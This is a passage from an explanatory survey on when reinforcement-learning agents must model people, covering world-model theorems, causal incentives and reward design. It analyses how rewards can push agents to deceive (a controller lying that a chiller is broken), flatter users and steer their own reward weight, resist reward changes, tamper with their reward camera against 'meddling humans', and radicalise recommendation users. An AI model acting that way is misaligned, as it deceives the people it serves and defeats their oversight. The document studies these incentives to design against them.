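### Randomised agents and hidden states

The original theorem covers only deterministic agents that see the whole state of the environment. But many RL agents choose actions partly at random, and no sensor shows everything about a person. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act randomly and to agents that see only part of the state.

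Randomised agents must also contain a world model, provided that $\delta$ is below 1/2. At 1/2 the result breaks down, because an agent could toss a coin for every either-or goal. It would win half its bets, which is at least half as many as the best possible agent wins, without any information about the operator. Below that threshold, the bound for $N$ alerts is

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{N}} + \frac{2L}{3N} + \frac{1}{N}, \qquad L = \ln \frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

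For the operator, again with $P=0.8$ and $\delta=0.2$, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Alerts | Goal depth | Bound, deterministic agent | Bound, randomised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.32 | 1.22 |
| 50 | 101 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

A bound above 1 is no constraint, so we can't conclude anything about a randomised agent from its competence at short goals. With deep goals, randomising hardly helps an agent avoid learning how the operator responds.

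Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are sufficient. For example, an optimal deterministic agent might have to choose between getting one unanswered alert, which has probability 0.2, and a run of restarts. It should choose a run of seven, which has probability 0.21, but not a run of eight, which has probability 0.17. Those two choices place the operator's response rate between 0.797 and 0.812. The agent only has to choose well between two sequences, so the theorem is harder to dismiss as a result about strange goals.

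The extension to hidden states is less convincing as an argument about experience. Suppose the state includes whether the operator is paying attention, and no sensor detects this. Cifuentes proves that an agent competent at goals about attention must still contain the probability that an alert makes an inattentive operator attentive. The agent can pursue such a goal by acting at random for as long as it takes, so it only has to get the opening bet right. It may achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if the agent also had to achieve the goal quickly.

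An agent that can't observe the operator's attention would struggle to learn this probability from experience, unless its rewards revealed it. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it may not need the probability. In Cifuentes's extreme example, every state looks the same to the agent, and it can be optimal without any information about the hidden probabilities.

### What an agent has to remember

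The theorems so far require the agent to stay within its failure rate on every goal in the class. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average and allows randomised policies. If the average regret is low and the goals are deep, the average error across all transition probabilities must be small.

That average error can be low even if the agent models people poorly. If 10 of a factory's 1,000 transition probabilities involve the operator, an error of 0.5 on each of those 10 adds only 0.005 to the average.

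Even perfect transition probabilities don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on the same occasion, as Nayebi proves in general. Suppose alerts and phone calls to the operator each work four times in five. The operator might be away a fifth of the time, when neither would work, or might always be there but miss a random fifth of the alerts and, independently, a random fifth of the calls. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, but when an alert fails, calling instead would have been useless in the first case and would probably have worked in the second. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent must distinguish an absent operator from a careless one.

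Nayebi's results on partial observation concern only what the agent will observe, so they avoid the difficulty with Cifuentes's hidden goals. A *test* specifies a series of actions and an event, such as the machine running a minute after an alert. The agent bets on whether the event will happen. An agent with low average regret must usually bet correctly when the odds are far from even.

These bets show only whether the event is more likely than not. To estimate its probability, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds. Suppose there are ten lotteries, whose chances of winning are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. An agent with accurate information about the operator bets on the restart rather than enter any of the first eight lotteries, but chooses the last two lotteries over the bet. The estimated probability of a restart is therefore 8/10.

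The theorem most relevant to human models concerns memory. Two histories can end with the same observation, such as a stopped machine with the operator standing nearby. Suppose the last ten alerts were genuine in one history, while in the other they were all false alarms and the operator no longer takes alerts seriously. The chance of a restart after the next alert is 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. An agent with the same memory in both cases has to bet the same way, so it will often be wrong in at least one.

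Nayebi turns this into a minimum regret. Let $\gamma$ be how far the two chances lie on either side of one half, at least, and let $q$ be how often the evaluation includes a pair of histories and a test where the memory is the same but the correct bets are opposite. Then the average regret is at least

$$q \cdot \frac{2\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

For the operator, $\gamma$ is 0.3, so the fraction is $0.6/1.6 = 0.375$. If one case in ten is like this, an agent that can't tell the two histories apart has an average regret of at least 0.0375. An agent with lower regret must be able to tell the histories apart in at least some of these cases.

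This forces an agent to track something connected with trust, but not necessarily trust itself. The agent could separate the two histories by counting recent false alarms, without representing what the operator believes. That count would fail if the operator learned that an engineer had fixed the alarm. If the evaluation includes histories with a repair notice, the agent's memory must separate those too, but it could do so with another rule.

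The theorem requires an agent's memory to distinguish between histories that call for different bets. The memory may also distinguish between histories that call for the same bet, so one that stored everything would satisfy the theorem. The agent therefore doesn't have to summarise the ways to gain and lose the operator's trust in a single variable, though doing so would be more convenient the more ways there are. Nayebi needs the further assumption that memories keep no unnecessary distinctions to prove that different agents' memories must match.

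An operator's trust can also vary without changing the correct bet. If the chance of a restart is 0.9 with a trusting operator and 0.6 with a suspicious one, an agent offered even odds should bet on a restart in both cases. An agent tested only at even odds therefore doesn't need to remember which kind of operator it has.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about actions in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*. In each episode, the agent faces one of several hidden conditions, which stays fixed throughout. If two conditions require different actions in the same state, a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between them when it reaches that state. For example, suppose an agent should alert a trusting operator but call the supervisor if the operator is suspicious. The agent always faces this choice, the wrong choice reduces its reward by 10 units, and discounting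 is negligible. If the agent's total reward is at most 1 unit below the best possible with either operator, the two distributions of memory states can overlap by at most 20%.

If calling the supervisor works nearly as well in both cases, the agent can always do that and ignore the operator's trust. Designers could therefore reduce what an agent has to learn about people by giving it an action that works whatever the person nearby is thinking.

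### Where people don't fit the theorems

People are part of the real environment, but the environment in a proof includes only the states that someone chose to describe. The factory example represents the operator only through one number, which also depends on the motor. If the operator presses the restart button after 90% of alerts and the motor starts on 89% of those occasions, the probability that the motor restarts after an alert is about 0.8. An agent could contain that number without any information about how much of it is due to the operator.

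Richens and colleagues suggest that simple navigation goals, with no other agents present, might explain how social cognition and other abilities arose. A world model could well support those abilities, but one learned in an empty building contains no transition probabilities that depend on people. A capable agent trained there would still have to learn about people.

People also learn, whereas the transition probabilities in these proofs never change. An operator who receives fifty pointless alerts during an extraction won't keep answering 80% of them. Including the operator's irritation in the state might fix this if the irritation passes overnight, because the agent can wait and try again. It doesn't work for lasting changes, because Richens and colleagues' proof requires the agent to return to the same state again and again. Once an operator has found out that the agent sends false alerts,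 there may be no sequence of actions that restores the earlier state.

Nayebi's memory theorem fits this case better, because what the operator has learned can be a hidden state that changes over time, as long as it changes according to fixed rules and the agent's history contains clues to it. Richens and Everitt (2024) earlier proved a related theorem about the causes of the reward, for agents that must adapt when the environment itself changes.

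None of the theorems applies to human behaviour that the agent's goals never depend on. Nayebi makes the general point that no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between states if its goals never depend on the difference. For example, a factory agent that only has to schedule robot deliveries might share a building with the operator for years without needing to predict anything the operator does. An agent near people therefore doesn't have to model them unless their reactions affect whether it succeeds.

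When they do, the theorems support a response model, because they recover the probability of an outcome given the agent's action. A mental-state model would follow only if the goals were about mental states. For example, by Cifuentes's theorem, an agent with the goal of making the operator believe the machine is safe would need accurate probabilities for changes in that belief. But to train such an agent, its designers would need a way to check what the operator believes. If they used a questionnaire, the agent could succeed by predicting the answers.

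## When a reward makes people relevant and when it does not

Suppose a controller decides each evening how many chillers will cool an office the next day, and it gets a higher reward when the chillers use less energy. People give off heat, so predicting how many will come to work can help the controller increase its reward. It's less clear that it has to model who they are, why they come or what they think of the temperature.

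Suppose the day's energy use is as follows:

| | Low heat load | High heat load |
|---|---|---|
| One chiller | 100 kWh | 300 kWh |
| Two chillers | 160 kWh | 220 kWh |

If the chance of a high load is $p$, one chiller will use $100 + 200p$ kWh on average and two will use $160 + 60p$ kWh. The controller should therefore run two chillers when $p$ is above 3/7 (about 0.43). Suppose the load is high on 80% of days when the office is full and on 10% of days when it is half empty. Then two chillers use less energy on average when the office is full (208 kWh against 260), and one uses less when it is half empty (120 kWh against 166).

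If the controller has an accurate forecast of $p$, no other fact about the people can improve its choice. Two hundred accountants and two hundred wedding guests need the same number of chillers if they produce the same $p$. The controller therefore doesn't need an aggregate model of attendance, though whoever makes the forecast still does.

### The causes of the reward

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove a theorem about which parts of its environment an agent must have learned if it can cope with changes to that environment. They draw the environment as a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. It contains the agent's decision, a *utility* (the quantity the agent tries to make large) and all the other variables that matter. For the chillers, the utility is energy use with a minus sign:

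$$\text{attendance} \to \text{heat load} \to \text{utility} \leftarrow \text{number of chillers}$$

A variable is an *ancestor* of the utility if a path of arrows leads from it to the utility. Attendance is an ancestor, and so is a train strike that keeps people at home. The number of sandwiches the canteen sells is not an ancestor, because it depends on attendance but has no effect on the chillers. If the controller sees how many parking spaces staff have booked, the bookings are also an ancestor, because they influence the controller's decision even though they produce no heat.

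A *distributional shift* is a change in how the environment produces these variables. The theorem covers shifts that fix a variable at some value or alter it by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, and random mixtures of such shifts. For example, the company might close half the office, or attendance might rise by twenty people every day. The agent knows what has changed but can't retrain. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment, and who has to make good decisions without experimenting on them.

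If an agent decides optimally under all these shifts, its decisions are almost always enough to reconstruct the arrows between the utility's ancestors and the probabilities that go with them. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction may miss weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to the agent's regret while that regret is small.

The proof relies on the point where the agent's choice switches, as with the factory agent's bets on alerts. Suppose researchers tell the controller that, with probability $q$, tomorrow's load is guaranteed to be low, and that otherwise the office will be full. An optimal controller runs two chillers until $q$ reaches about 0.46. At that point the overall chance of a high load must be 3/7, or about 0.43, so the chance of a high load in a full office is $0.43/0.54 \approx 0.8$.

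*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the intuition that to control the utility despite disturbances, an agent must know how the utility's direct causes affect it, what affects those causes and how, and so on upstream.

The causes of energy use can include people's beliefs. If staff stay at home because they believe the trains aren't running, that belief indirectly affects energy use. A controller that still makes good decisions when told that the staff have been misinformed about the trains must have learned how the belief affects attendance. The theorem can therefore require a controller to model mental states even when its reward concerns only energy.

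However, it does so only for an agent that can handle changes in people's beliefs, and most controllers never have to. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer shifts to have learned less of the causal structure. The theorem also doesn't apply if, apart from its own decision, the agent observes everything that determines the utility. A controller that could measure the load before choosing would need only the table of energy use, no matter how attendance changed.

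The proof also excludes most RL, because it assumes that the agent's decision can affect the utility only directly, not by changing something else that affects it. The chiller diagram satisfies this assumption because no arrow leads from the number of chillers to attendance or the heat load. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes the restriction, extending the result to agents whose decisions affect the utility by changing their environment.

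### Models that predict only value

An agent that plans for one reward in one stable environment can manage with a much less faithful model. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the way planning uses a model, which is to update estimates of value:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r + \gamma v(s')\,]$$

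Here $v$ gives a value to each situation, and the average is over the actions that the policy $\pi$ picks and the next situations $s'$ that the model predicts. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions $v$ if they give the same result for every pair of policy and function. An agent can then use either model for planning with those policies and functions, and it makes no difference which.

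Suppose tomorrow's office will be full of staff with probability 0.3, full of visitors with probability 0.5 and empty with probability 0.2. A full office has a value of 4, whether it is full of staff or visitors, and an empty one has a value of 9, so the average is $0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 9 = 5$. A model that assigns probability 0.8 to staff and 0 to visitors also gives 5, so it plans as well as a correct model despite being badly wrong about who is coming. But if the value of an office full of visitors drops to 2, the true average falls to 4 while the wrong model still gives 5.

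Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of adequate models shrinks as the agent has to handle more policies and value functions, until only the true model is left. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities contain 39,600 free numbers. A model that gets ten independent value functions right for every action can still leave 36,000 of those numbers free, while a hundred such functions leave none. So an agent with one reward can be wrong about people in many ways without performing any worse, but it has much less room for such errors if it must serve many different goals.

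MuZero, a DeepMind system, is the best-known example of this approach. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues trained its model to predict only the reward, the value and the policy. Its internal state did not have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to reconstruct the screen. MuZero still matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. A similar agent in an office with cameras would not need to represent what the visitors were wearing.

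But some training methods train a model to predict things the agent doesn't need. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model trained to reconstruct its observations has to retain every kind of information in them. Methods that keep whatever helps to predict future observations may retain information about people walking in the background, because someone's current position helps to predict their next one. An agent could therefore learn to model people even when doing so doesn't help it earn reward.

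In *CausalDreamer*, Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) tried to sort such information after training by dividing a video world model's representation into four groups, based on whether the agent could control the information and whether it helped predict the reward. When only the background of a scene changed, most of the resulting change in the representation fell outside the reward-relevant groups. Planning scores on familiar tasks also rose from 0.175 to 0.199, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1. However, the four groups together still had to reconstruct the original representation, so the method separates irrelevant information without deleting it.

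### People the agent cannot influence

An *exogenous* variable is one that the agent's actions don't affect. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, split the state into an exogenous part $x$ and the rest, $e$, so that

$$P(e',x' \mid e,x,a) = P(x' \mid x)\,P(e' \mid e,x,a)$$

The next $x$ depends only on the current $x$, not on the agent's action $a$. If part of the reward depends only on $x$ and is added to the rest, the agent can ignore that part and still find the best policy.

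Suppose a full office uses an extra 50 kWh for computers, and the controller's reward now counts that energy. The increase is the same whether one chiller is running or two, so it can't change the decision. The controller can't influence the heat load either, but a high load adds 200 kWh with one chiller and only 60 with two. The controller has to forecast the load because it changes which action is better.

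The same distinction holds outside the office. Wang and colleagues describe someone who opens a curtain to let in sunlight. The weather affects how much light comes in, but opening the curtain is the best action in any weather. A sailor can't control the wind either, but has to adjust the sails to it. Similarly, after Dietterich and colleagues remove the exogenous part of the reward from their equations, the exogenous state remains in the problem the agent has to solve.

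People are often exogenous in this sense. Dietterich and colleagues give the example of a mobile phone network whose reward depends on how many users have a slow connection. The number, location and behaviour of those users vary with news, special events and traffic accidents, which the network does not control. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that control networks, cites a 14% gain in cellular capacity from forecasting congestion. Such a forecast needs only an aggregate model, even though the congestion results from individual people's decisions to make calls.

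Whether people are exogenous also depends on the agent's size and powers. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) treats market prices as independent of a retail investor's decisions. That is reasonable for someone with a few thousand dollars, but a large fund can move prices by trading. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) counts customer demand as exogenous only "in the absence of pricing decisions". An agent that only orders stock can forecast demand from past sales, but one that also sets prices has to account for how customers respond to them.

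This response is harder to learn than a forecast because each day the agent sees only what customers did at the price it charged, not what they would have done at another price. *Aligning Learning and Endogenous Decision-Making* (2025) explains that this is why a standard way of training forecasts for exogenous quantities fails when decisions affect the quantity being forecast. An agent that learns from experience can get around the problem by experimenting on its customers with different prices.

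### An operator who can override the controller

Suppose the forecast gives the office a 0.3 chance of a high load. One chiller will use 160 kWh on average and two will use 178, so the controller should run one. But one chiller can't keep the rooms cool under a high load, and a human operator may respond by overriding the controller and running everything at full power. This raises the day's energy use from 300 kWh to 500. If the operator does so on a fraction $h$ of these hot days, the average for one chiller becomes

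$$0.7 \times 100 + 0.3 \times [\,300(1-h) + 500h\,] = 160 + 60h$$

Running two chillers still averages 178 kWh because the rooms stay cool. Running one averages 166 kWh with a patient operator, who intervenes on one hot day in ten, but 196 kWh with an impatient operator, who intervenes on six in ten. One chiller is therefore better with the patient operator, and two are better with the impatient one. The load forecast is the same in both cases, so it no longer includes everything about people that affects the controller's best choice.

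The diagram now has a second path from the decision to the utility:

$$\text{number of chillers} \to \text{room temperature} \to \text{override} \to \text{utility}$$

Richens and Everitt's proof excludes this kind of path, while Ceriscioli and Mohan's allows it. A controller that stays near-optimal as operators come and go needs a response model, but the model can be crude, since it only has to determine whether $h$ is above or below 0.3. If the designers accept wasting up to 18 kWh on such a day, the controller can always run two chillers without learning anything about the operator.

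The controller has a stronger reason to model the operator if it can send messages. Suppose it runs one chiller and tells the impatient operator that the rooms will be cooler by eleven, which reduces $h$ from 0.6 to 0.2. Average energy use falls to 172 kWh, which is lower than with two chillers. If the controller falsely says that the second chiller is broken, $h$ might fall to 0.05 and the average to 163 kWh. A reward based only on energy use would therefore favour the lie. The controller needs only a response model to discover that the lie works, but a mental-state model would help it predict when the operator will stop believing it.

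### An agent rewarded for lower carbon dioxide

Silver and Sutton suggest that a science agent trying to reduce global warming could be rewarded based on measured carbon dioxide levels. This reward seems not to involve people, because an instrument measures the gas and nobody's opinion changes the reading.

People burn most of the fuel, clear the forests and decide what to build. Silver and Sutton's science agent can run simulations and suggest experiments or interventions, but its suggestions don't reduce carbon dioxide until somebody acts on them. Suppose the agent can propose a capture plant that would remove 100 units a year or an insulation standard that would save 10. If the plant has a 2% chance of being funded and the standard has a 40% chance of being adopted, the expected reduction is 2 units a year for the plant and 4 for the standard. An agent that considered only the physics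 would choose the plant, even though the standard has the larger expected effect.

The agent may also be able to change those chances. If better lobbying raised the plant's chance of funding from 2% to 5%, the plant's expected effect would rise from 2 units to 5. Doubling its capacity would raise the expected effect only to 4. In this example the agent gains more from learning about ministers than about chemistry. It could avoid persuasion by running its own capture machines, but running enough of them to affect the atmosphere would require land, electricity and permits, which people control.

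A reward can make people relevant without providing enough information to learn about them. Dietterich and colleagues show how exogenous variation slows learning. In the bound they use, the number of trials grows with the variance of the total reward and with the inverse square of the error allowed. If a proposal's effect is a hundredth of the ordinary variation in carbon dioxide, the agent would need on the order of 10,000 trials to detect it, or about 10,000 years at one reading a year. A successful agent would have to learn from faster signals, such as whether officials answer its proposals, and use a world model to connect them to the distant reward.

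The result would be different if the agent designed filters and tested them in a sealed chamber that it operated itself. Its reward could come from the same kind of carbon dioxide sensor, but its actions would affect the reading without any person's involvement.

### A two-part test

We can tell whether a reward calls for modeling people by asking two questions. Do people affect the reward in a way that can change which action is best? If so, can the agent influence those people?

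| Agent and reward | Do people influence the reward? | Can the agent influence them? | Human model needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter designer, gas in a sealed chamber | No | Irrelevant | None |
| Chiller controller, energy use, no overrides | Yes | No | Aggregate |
| Small investor, profit | Yes | No | Aggregate |
| Chiller controller, energy use, possible override | Yes | Yes | Response |
| Shop that sets its own prices, profit | Yes | Yes | Response |
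| Science agent, atmospheric carbon dioxide | Yes | Yes | Response, and probably mental-state |

The last column lists what a near-optimal agent needs. An agent that is allowed some regret may need less. Training an agent to reconstruct everything its cameras record may teach it more than the column lists. The test also doesn't show when a response model has to become a mental-state model, because that depends on how often people's circumstances change.

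An agent may affect people even when they don't affect its reward. In Wang and colleagues' example, opening the curtain scares away a bird, but the bird has no effect on the sunlight. A warehouse robot rewarded only for deliveries might similarly frighten the cleaners, and its reward would give it no reason to predict or avoid this.

The answer to the second question can change while the reward stays the same. If designers give the chiller controller a messaging tool for reporting faults, the controller can also use it to ask staff to work from home on hot days. Attendance can then depend on what the controller does, so forecasting it is no longer enough.

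## Rewards that come from people

The chiller controller gets its reward from an electricity meter, so people affect its reward only when they change how much energy the building uses. Many other rewards measure people directly. Silver and Sutton list 23 quantities that could serve as grounded rewards, and more than half concern people's bodies, behaviour, feelings or money.

### Silver and Sutton's list of signals

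We can sort the list by what each signal measures:

| Kind of signal | Items on the list | Human model that helps to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical measurements | Climate metrics, yields, power, distance, speed, efficiency, energy consumption, error rates, accuracy | Often none |
| Bodies and behaviour | Health metrics, exam results, visits, likes | Response, sometimes mental-state or evaluator |
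| Reports | Hunger, pleasure and pain | Evaluator |
| Institutions | Cost, profit, sales, productivity, stocks, income, economic indicators | Anything from aggregate to mental-state |

One item, "success", can't be categorized until somebody defines it. A few others could belong in a different category. "Yields" could mean wheat yields or bond yields, and a translator's error rate depends on what readers count as an error.

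An agent can make a motor more efficient without any human model, but some physical measurements, such as carbon dioxide levels, depend on people. A heart-rate monitor is also a physical instrument, but the health assistant can lower a user's resting heart rate only by getting the user to act, so it needs a response model. A language tutor that earns reward from exam results would benefit from a mental-state model, which would let it work out what a student has misunderstood. If an examiner marks essays by hand, the tutor could also raise the results by learning the examiner's tastes, which requires an evaluator model. A like is both a behaviour and a judgement, so an agent that predicts likes well also has an evaluator model.

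No instrument measures hunger or pain directly, so the agent has to rely on what people report. If those reports are its reward, anything that predicts them is an evaluator model.

Profits and prices result from many people's decisions, and the model an agent needs depends on whether it can influence those people. A share price depends partly on what traders believe about a company, so a mental-state model of the traders would be useful to an agent that can publish news about the company.

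### Prejudgement and grounded reports

Suppose the health assistant can recommend tablets or a glass of water for a headache. A doctor who rates the advice before anyone tries it gives the tablets 9 out of 10 and the water 4. But this user drinks too little water. On a ten-point pain scale, tablets would reduce the headache from 6 to 4, and water would reduce it to 2.

If the doctor's rating is the reward, the assistant will recommend tablets. It needs an evaluator model of the doctor but no information about headaches, and it will never find out that water works better. Silver and Sutton attribute this limit on performance to human prejudgement. If the reward is instead the drop in pain that the user reports an hour later, water earns 4 points and tablets earn 2, so the assistant can discover that water works better, which the doctor didn't know.

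But the user's report is still a person's judgement, and the assistant's messages can change it. Suppose telling the user "most people feel much better by now" lowers the reported pain by another point without easing the headache. The assistant can discover this by trial and error, as it discovered the water. So a grounded report gives the assistant a reason to learn both about headaches and about how this user fills in reports.

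### The two-level scheme

Silver and Sutton accept that an agent rewarded by one fixed signal would not make a general-purpose assistant, because users want different things. In their two-level scheme, a neural network calculates a reward that depends on the user's goal. It might combine heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wants to get fitter, or return exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. The user's reported satisfaction then adjusts the network, and Silver and Sutton hope that a little of this feedback can guide a lot of independent learning by the agent.

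Here is a very small version. Let $s$ be the extra hours the user sleeps per night and $m$ the number of messages the user answers in a week, which the designers include as a sign that the user is taking part. The network calculates

$$R = s + w\,m$$

and the user's feedback adjusts the weight $w$. The assistant can spend the week asking the user to put the phone away at ten, or it can praise the user's progress.

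| | Extra sleep | Messages answered | Reward at $w=0.1$ | Reward at $w=0.3$ | Satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the phone | 0.8 hours | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 5 |
| Praise | 0.1 hours | 4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 8 |

At $w=0.1$ the assistant asks about the phone, and the user sleeps much better but finds the requests annoying. Once $w$ rises above about 0.23, praising the user brings more reward. The upper level of the scheme selects the weight that produces the most satisfaction, which is a value like 0.3. The user is now happier with the assistant but has lost most of the extra sleep. The reward still comes only from measured quantities, and no one directly rewarded the assistant for flattery.

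The upper level could find this weight without a human model by trying one value after another, but if each trial takes a month, twelve trials take a year. A system that could predict what the user will enjoy would find the best weight much sooner, so the upper level rewards having an evaluator model. Silver and Sutton note that the user's feedback can also be seen as the agent's overall objective, with the network as a means of maximising it. On that view, predicting the user's ratings would help the whole system meet its objective.

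The ratings alone provide little information. A weekly score from 1 to 10 provides at most 3.3 bits, or about 173 bits a year. An assistant trained from scratch would probably have to learn the user's tastes mostly from other behaviour, such as which messages the user ignores.

An assistant that plans ahead has a further reason to predict the ratings. Suppose $w$ is still 0.1, and one week of praise would earn a rating high enough to raise $w$ to 0.3. The assistant gives up 0.4 that week, because praise earns 0.5 and asking about the phone earns 0.9. In every later week it earns 1.3 instead of 0.9. Its total reward is higher from the third week on, so it gains by using the user to change its own reward.

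In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe a design principle against this called current-RF optimization, in which the agent judges possible futures by its current reward function (RF). With $w=0.1$, a future full of praise is worth 0.5 a week and a future of asking about the phone is worth 0.9, so the assistant has no reason to push for the change. But if it foresees how a new weight would alter its behaviour, the same calculation gives it a reason to stop the user from changing $w$, even when the user is right to do so.

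*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) sets a stricter requirement: the process that learns the reward must be *uninfluenceable*. The agent then can't manipulate what the process learns, and learning the reward resembles gathering evidence about a fixed fact. In one example where the requirement isn't met, an algorithm is supposed to ask a user for a secret password. It indirectly earns reward when the user enters the right one, so it has a reason to tell the user the password. The two-level scheme doesn't meet the requirement as long as the user reads the assistant's messages before rating it.

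### Hypotheses about where reward comes from

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced RL agent would go further and take control of the process that delivers its reward. Cohen and Hutter summarise the argument for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation.

"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" describes a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. At first, the agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: the reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It will then receive a reward of 1 whatever the box displays, and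 from then on it will try to maximise the number the camera sees.

Some numbers show how strongly an agent would have to favour the first hypothesis to leave the camera alone. Suppose the box usually displays 0.6, the test costs the agent 0.1 in lost work, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, so that an extra 0.4 on every future step is worth $0.4/(1-0.99) = 40$. If $p$ is the probability that the reward follows the camera, the test is worthwhile when

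$$40\,p > 0.1$$

or when $p$ is above 1 in 400. An agent that is 99% sure the reward follows the box should still run the test.

The argument assumes that the agent thinks of the camera hypothesis, has no strong built-in bias against it, can run the test without losing much, and is rational enough to see that the test is worthwhile. Cohen and Hutter conclude that such an agent would probably leave people no energy to live on, because it could always use more to protect the camera. This conclusion also assumes that an agent can gain that much power and would defeat people who tried to stop it.

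The health assistant's reward might depend on how rested the user feels, the rating the user enters, or the number stored in the app's database. If it depends on how the user feels, the assistant benefits from a mental-state model of the user. If it depends on the rating, the assistant benefits from an evaluator model. If it depends on the stored number and the assistant can edit the database, the assistant no longer needs to predict the user's opinion, but it would still have to predict anyone who might notice the change and restore the old number. Cohen and Hutter list "meddling humans" alongside asteroids and cosmic rays as things that might damage the camera. An agent that takes control of its reward could therefore still have a reason to model people, though a different one.

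Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses the objection that trained agents may not pursue reward in this sense. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) explains that this could happen because many RL agents choose plans by consulting a learned value function, not the reward itself. People who have never taken an addictive drug often avoid it because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would feel rewarding. In the same way, an agent that has learned to value high numbers on the box might rate the piece of paper as worthless and never try it. This weakens the argument, because whether an agent runs the test then depends on what it has come to value and not only on whether it is rational. But it doesn't offer much of a guarantee, since nobody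 knows how to make sure that an agent learns to value the box.

Current-RF optimization wouldn't help here, because the piece of paper falsifies the reward function's input and leaves the function itself unchanged. Cohen and Hutter suggest that researchers look for designs that violate their assumptions, and that governments might ban agents that use extensive computation to plan over the long term "in environments that include humans".

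### An incentive to predict and an incentive to influence

An agent may have a reason to predict something about a person without any reason to change it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give tests for telling these apart, using the causal influence diagrams that Richens and Everitt later used in their theorem. Their main safety example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The user has some original opinions, the posts may alter them, and the altered opinions affect what the user clicks on:

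$$\text{original opinions} \to \text{influenced opinions} \to \text{clicks}$$

The choice of posts affects both the influenced opinions and the clicks.

A variable has *value of information* if the agent could do better by observing it before deciding. A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy would, in some case, change its decision when the variable changed. A response incentive is a fact about optimal policies, whereas a response model is part of an agent. A user's original opinions can meet both conditions, because the best posts for a gardener differ from the best posts for a football fan. But the system can't change the opinions a user held before it started, so it only has a reason to predict them.

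There is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if the agent can affect its utility by changing that variable. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a path

$$\text{decision} \to \dots \to \text{variable} \to \dots \to \text{utility}$$

The influenced opinions are on such a path. The test shows only that an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show how strong the incentive is, because that depends on numerical values.

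Suppose a user clicks on 30% of gardening posts and 20% of angry political posts, but seeing ten angry posts would raise the user's click rate on them to 50%. Over twenty posts, a system that shows only gardening gets 6 clicks on average. A system that shows only angry politics gets 2 clicks from the first ten posts and 5 from the next ten, for a total of 7, so it gets more clicks by making the user angrier.

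Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. The predicted click rate for angry posts then stays at 20%, which gives 4 clicks against 6 for gardening, so the recommender gains nothing by making the user angrier. The prediction has to be about the original user, so designers might train the model on how people respond to each post when they see it on its own. The redesign removes the reason to influence the user's opinions, but the recommender still needs a model of the user to predict what they like.

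Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this into a general method. They call part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, as with someone's political beliefs. The agent chooses its action $a$ to maximise

$$U(a,\, Z_{\bar a})$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ is what the delicate part would have been if the agent had taken some default action $\bar a$ instead. The agent gets credit for everything its action achieves except what it achieves by changing $Z$.

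In an illustration by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and calculate the reward as if the person were still on the path. The agent therefore gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, so it still responds to where the person is.

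Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users' preferences changed less than with ordinary training, and the recommendations were about as accurate. But the preferences still drifted, because the simulation assumed that people become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive to influence people therefore protects them only if they are fairly robust to unintended influence, and Farquhar and colleagues have no general way to prove that they are.

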